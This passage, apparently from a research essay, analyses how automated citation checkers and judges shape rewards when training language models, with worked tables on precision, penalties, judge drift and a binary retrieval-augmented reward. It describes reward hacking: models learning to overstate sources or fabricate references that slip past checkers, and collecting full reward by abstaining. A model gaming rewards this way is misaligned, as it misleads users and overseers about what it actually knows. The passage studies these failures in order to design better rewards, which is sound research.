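A harder problem is a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. To measure this, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 198 pairs of claims in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one goes further than the passage supports. For example, a passage gives the number of people an Ebola patient typically infects as around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gives it as 2.0.

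Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how well the passage supported each claim. With ordinary instructions, they scored the more careful claim no higher than the other in 47.2% of cases. When they were told to consider whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording, this fell to 24.5%. Adding irrelevant criteria instead didn't help, so the improvement came from asking about strength and not merely from a longer prompt.

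If the judge gives a careful claim about a source the same score as an overstated one, training won't teach the model to be careful. If another part of the reward also favours confident or specific answers, training will teach the model to overstate real sources.

### How a checker's mistakes change the reward

Naboulsi measured how well automated checking works on references written from memory. Database lookup alone matched the hand labels for only 46% of 50 citations, and adding a judge with web search raised agreement to 96%. That result is less impressive given that 88% of the citations were real, so a checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%.

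A second, harder sample of 150 citations contained 73 fabrications. The checker caught 57 of them, a recall of 0.78. It also flagged 16 of the 77 genuine citations, so its precision, the share of flagged citations that were fabricated, was 0.78 as well.

Precision depends on how many fabrications there are to find. Suppose a model writes 100 references, 30 of them fabricated, and the checker makes errors at the same rates:

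| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| 70 real references | 55 | 15 |
| 30 fabricated references | 7 | 23 |

Of the 62 references that pass, about 11% are fabricated, down from 30%. But the checker also rejects 15 real references, and its precision falls to about 0.62.

We can use the same error rates to calculate the reward a model would get in training. Suppose a reference earns 1 point if it passes and 0 if the model leaves it out.

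| Points lost if a reference fails | Average for a fabricated reference | Average for a real reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.22 | +0.79 |
| 1 | −0.56 | +0.58 |
| 3 | −2.12 | +0.17 |
| 9 | −6.81 | −1.08 |

Without a penalty, fabrication still earns points on average, even though the checker catches most of it. With a penalty of 9, which would suit a 90% confidence threshold if the checker were perfect, even real references lose points on average, and the model would score highest by citing nothing. A penalty between about 0.3 and 3.8 correctly ranks real references first, omission second and fabrication last.

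This calculation assumes the errors are random. They wouldn't stay random during training, because training reinforces the fabrications that pass. The checker's error rate on a model's early answers may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on later ones.

### Paywalls, case law and a judge that drifts

Some of a checker's errors depend on the subject. After a hand check of 20 citations that the databases had accepted as real found only 12 correct, Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 such citations. The judge couldn't settle 3.6% of the medical citations and 2.1% of the academic ones. In at least a quarter of the unsettled medical cases, the judge's output showed that a website had blocked access. A reward that counts unsettled references as failures would therefore discourage citing articles behind paywalls.

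Giving citations the benefit of the doubt has the opposite problem, because unsupported claims can pass. One of the prompts that Shao and colleagues used to evaluate reports has the judge count a claim as supported when only the source's title is available and it looks relevant.

Case law is hard to check for other reasons. The academic databases don't cover it, and CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, has gaps for state courts. When the judge did find a case, it tended to confirm only that the case existed. Across the whole study, the judge recorded no unsupported citations, which is much more likely to reflect shallow checking than perfect accuracy.

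Checking that cited cases exist can miss many other errors. Commercial legal research tools search a database of real cases before answering, yet Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that they still erred 17% to 33% of the time. The study's count included wrong statements of law and real cases that didn't support the answer, which can occur even when every cited case exists. Naboulsi cites the study as evidence that fabrication persists despite retrieval, but its error rates don't measure fabrication alone.

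A judge that uses the live web can also change during training. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the share of citations the judge called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. At first, this coincided with a rise in verdicts for which the judge reported no lookups, from 1.6% to 12.9%. The lookups later recovered, but the share called fabricated stayed near 50%. If that happened during training, the model would start losing points for references that had previously earned them. A developer could detect the change by regularly testing the judge on a fixed set of references whose status is known.

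### When the model answers without search

A model trained to copy identifiers from search results has nothing to copy when it answers from memory, so there is little reason to expect the habit to carry over. Similarly, in the *FLAME* experiments, training a model on biographies written with retrieval didn't make it more accurate when it answered without retrieval.

Another approach lets only the grader consult sources. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models that answered from memory. For each training question, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. A larger model compared the whole answer with relevant passages from those pages and gave 1 point if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

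The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and on GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier. The shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, are calculated from the published error rates and accuracy.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
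| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| No answer | 8% | 55.2% | 1% | 27.5% |

After training, the model gave many fewer wrong answers but only slightly fewer right ones. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before, so training hadn't erased the information. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

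Chen and colleagues also trained the same model with a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10 without seeing any sources. The share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, whereas it fell to 37.5% under the binary reward. The smaller Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. The increases are small, and the two rewards differ in more than access to sources, but this is direct evidence that the choice of grader affects how much a model makes up. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the source-blind judge's score by only 0.1.

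Unlike the three-way reward, the binary reward gives "I don't know" the same point as a right answer, so a model could get the full reward by never answering. The main safeguard was a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Rewards that score the share of correct claims often need protection against short answers too, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes such a reward, which adds credit for detail and relevance.

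The binary reward would need changes before it could discourage fabricated references. It penalises an answer only if a retrieved page contradicts it, and web pages almost never state that a paper doesn't exist. A wholly invented title would therefore usually pass, though a real title with the wrong authors might fail if the retrieved pages included the paper's own.

For references, the grader would have to treat a failed search as evidence that a source is fabricated, which would penalize some real works that are hard to find. It would also need many searches. DR Tulu's training run scored about a million answers (4,000 steps, each with eight answers to each of 32 prompts). At five references per answer, a run of that size would need about five million searches, though saving the results for repeated references would reduce the number.

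None of these experiments tested the trained models on references from memory, as the experiment with invented papers proposed earlier would.
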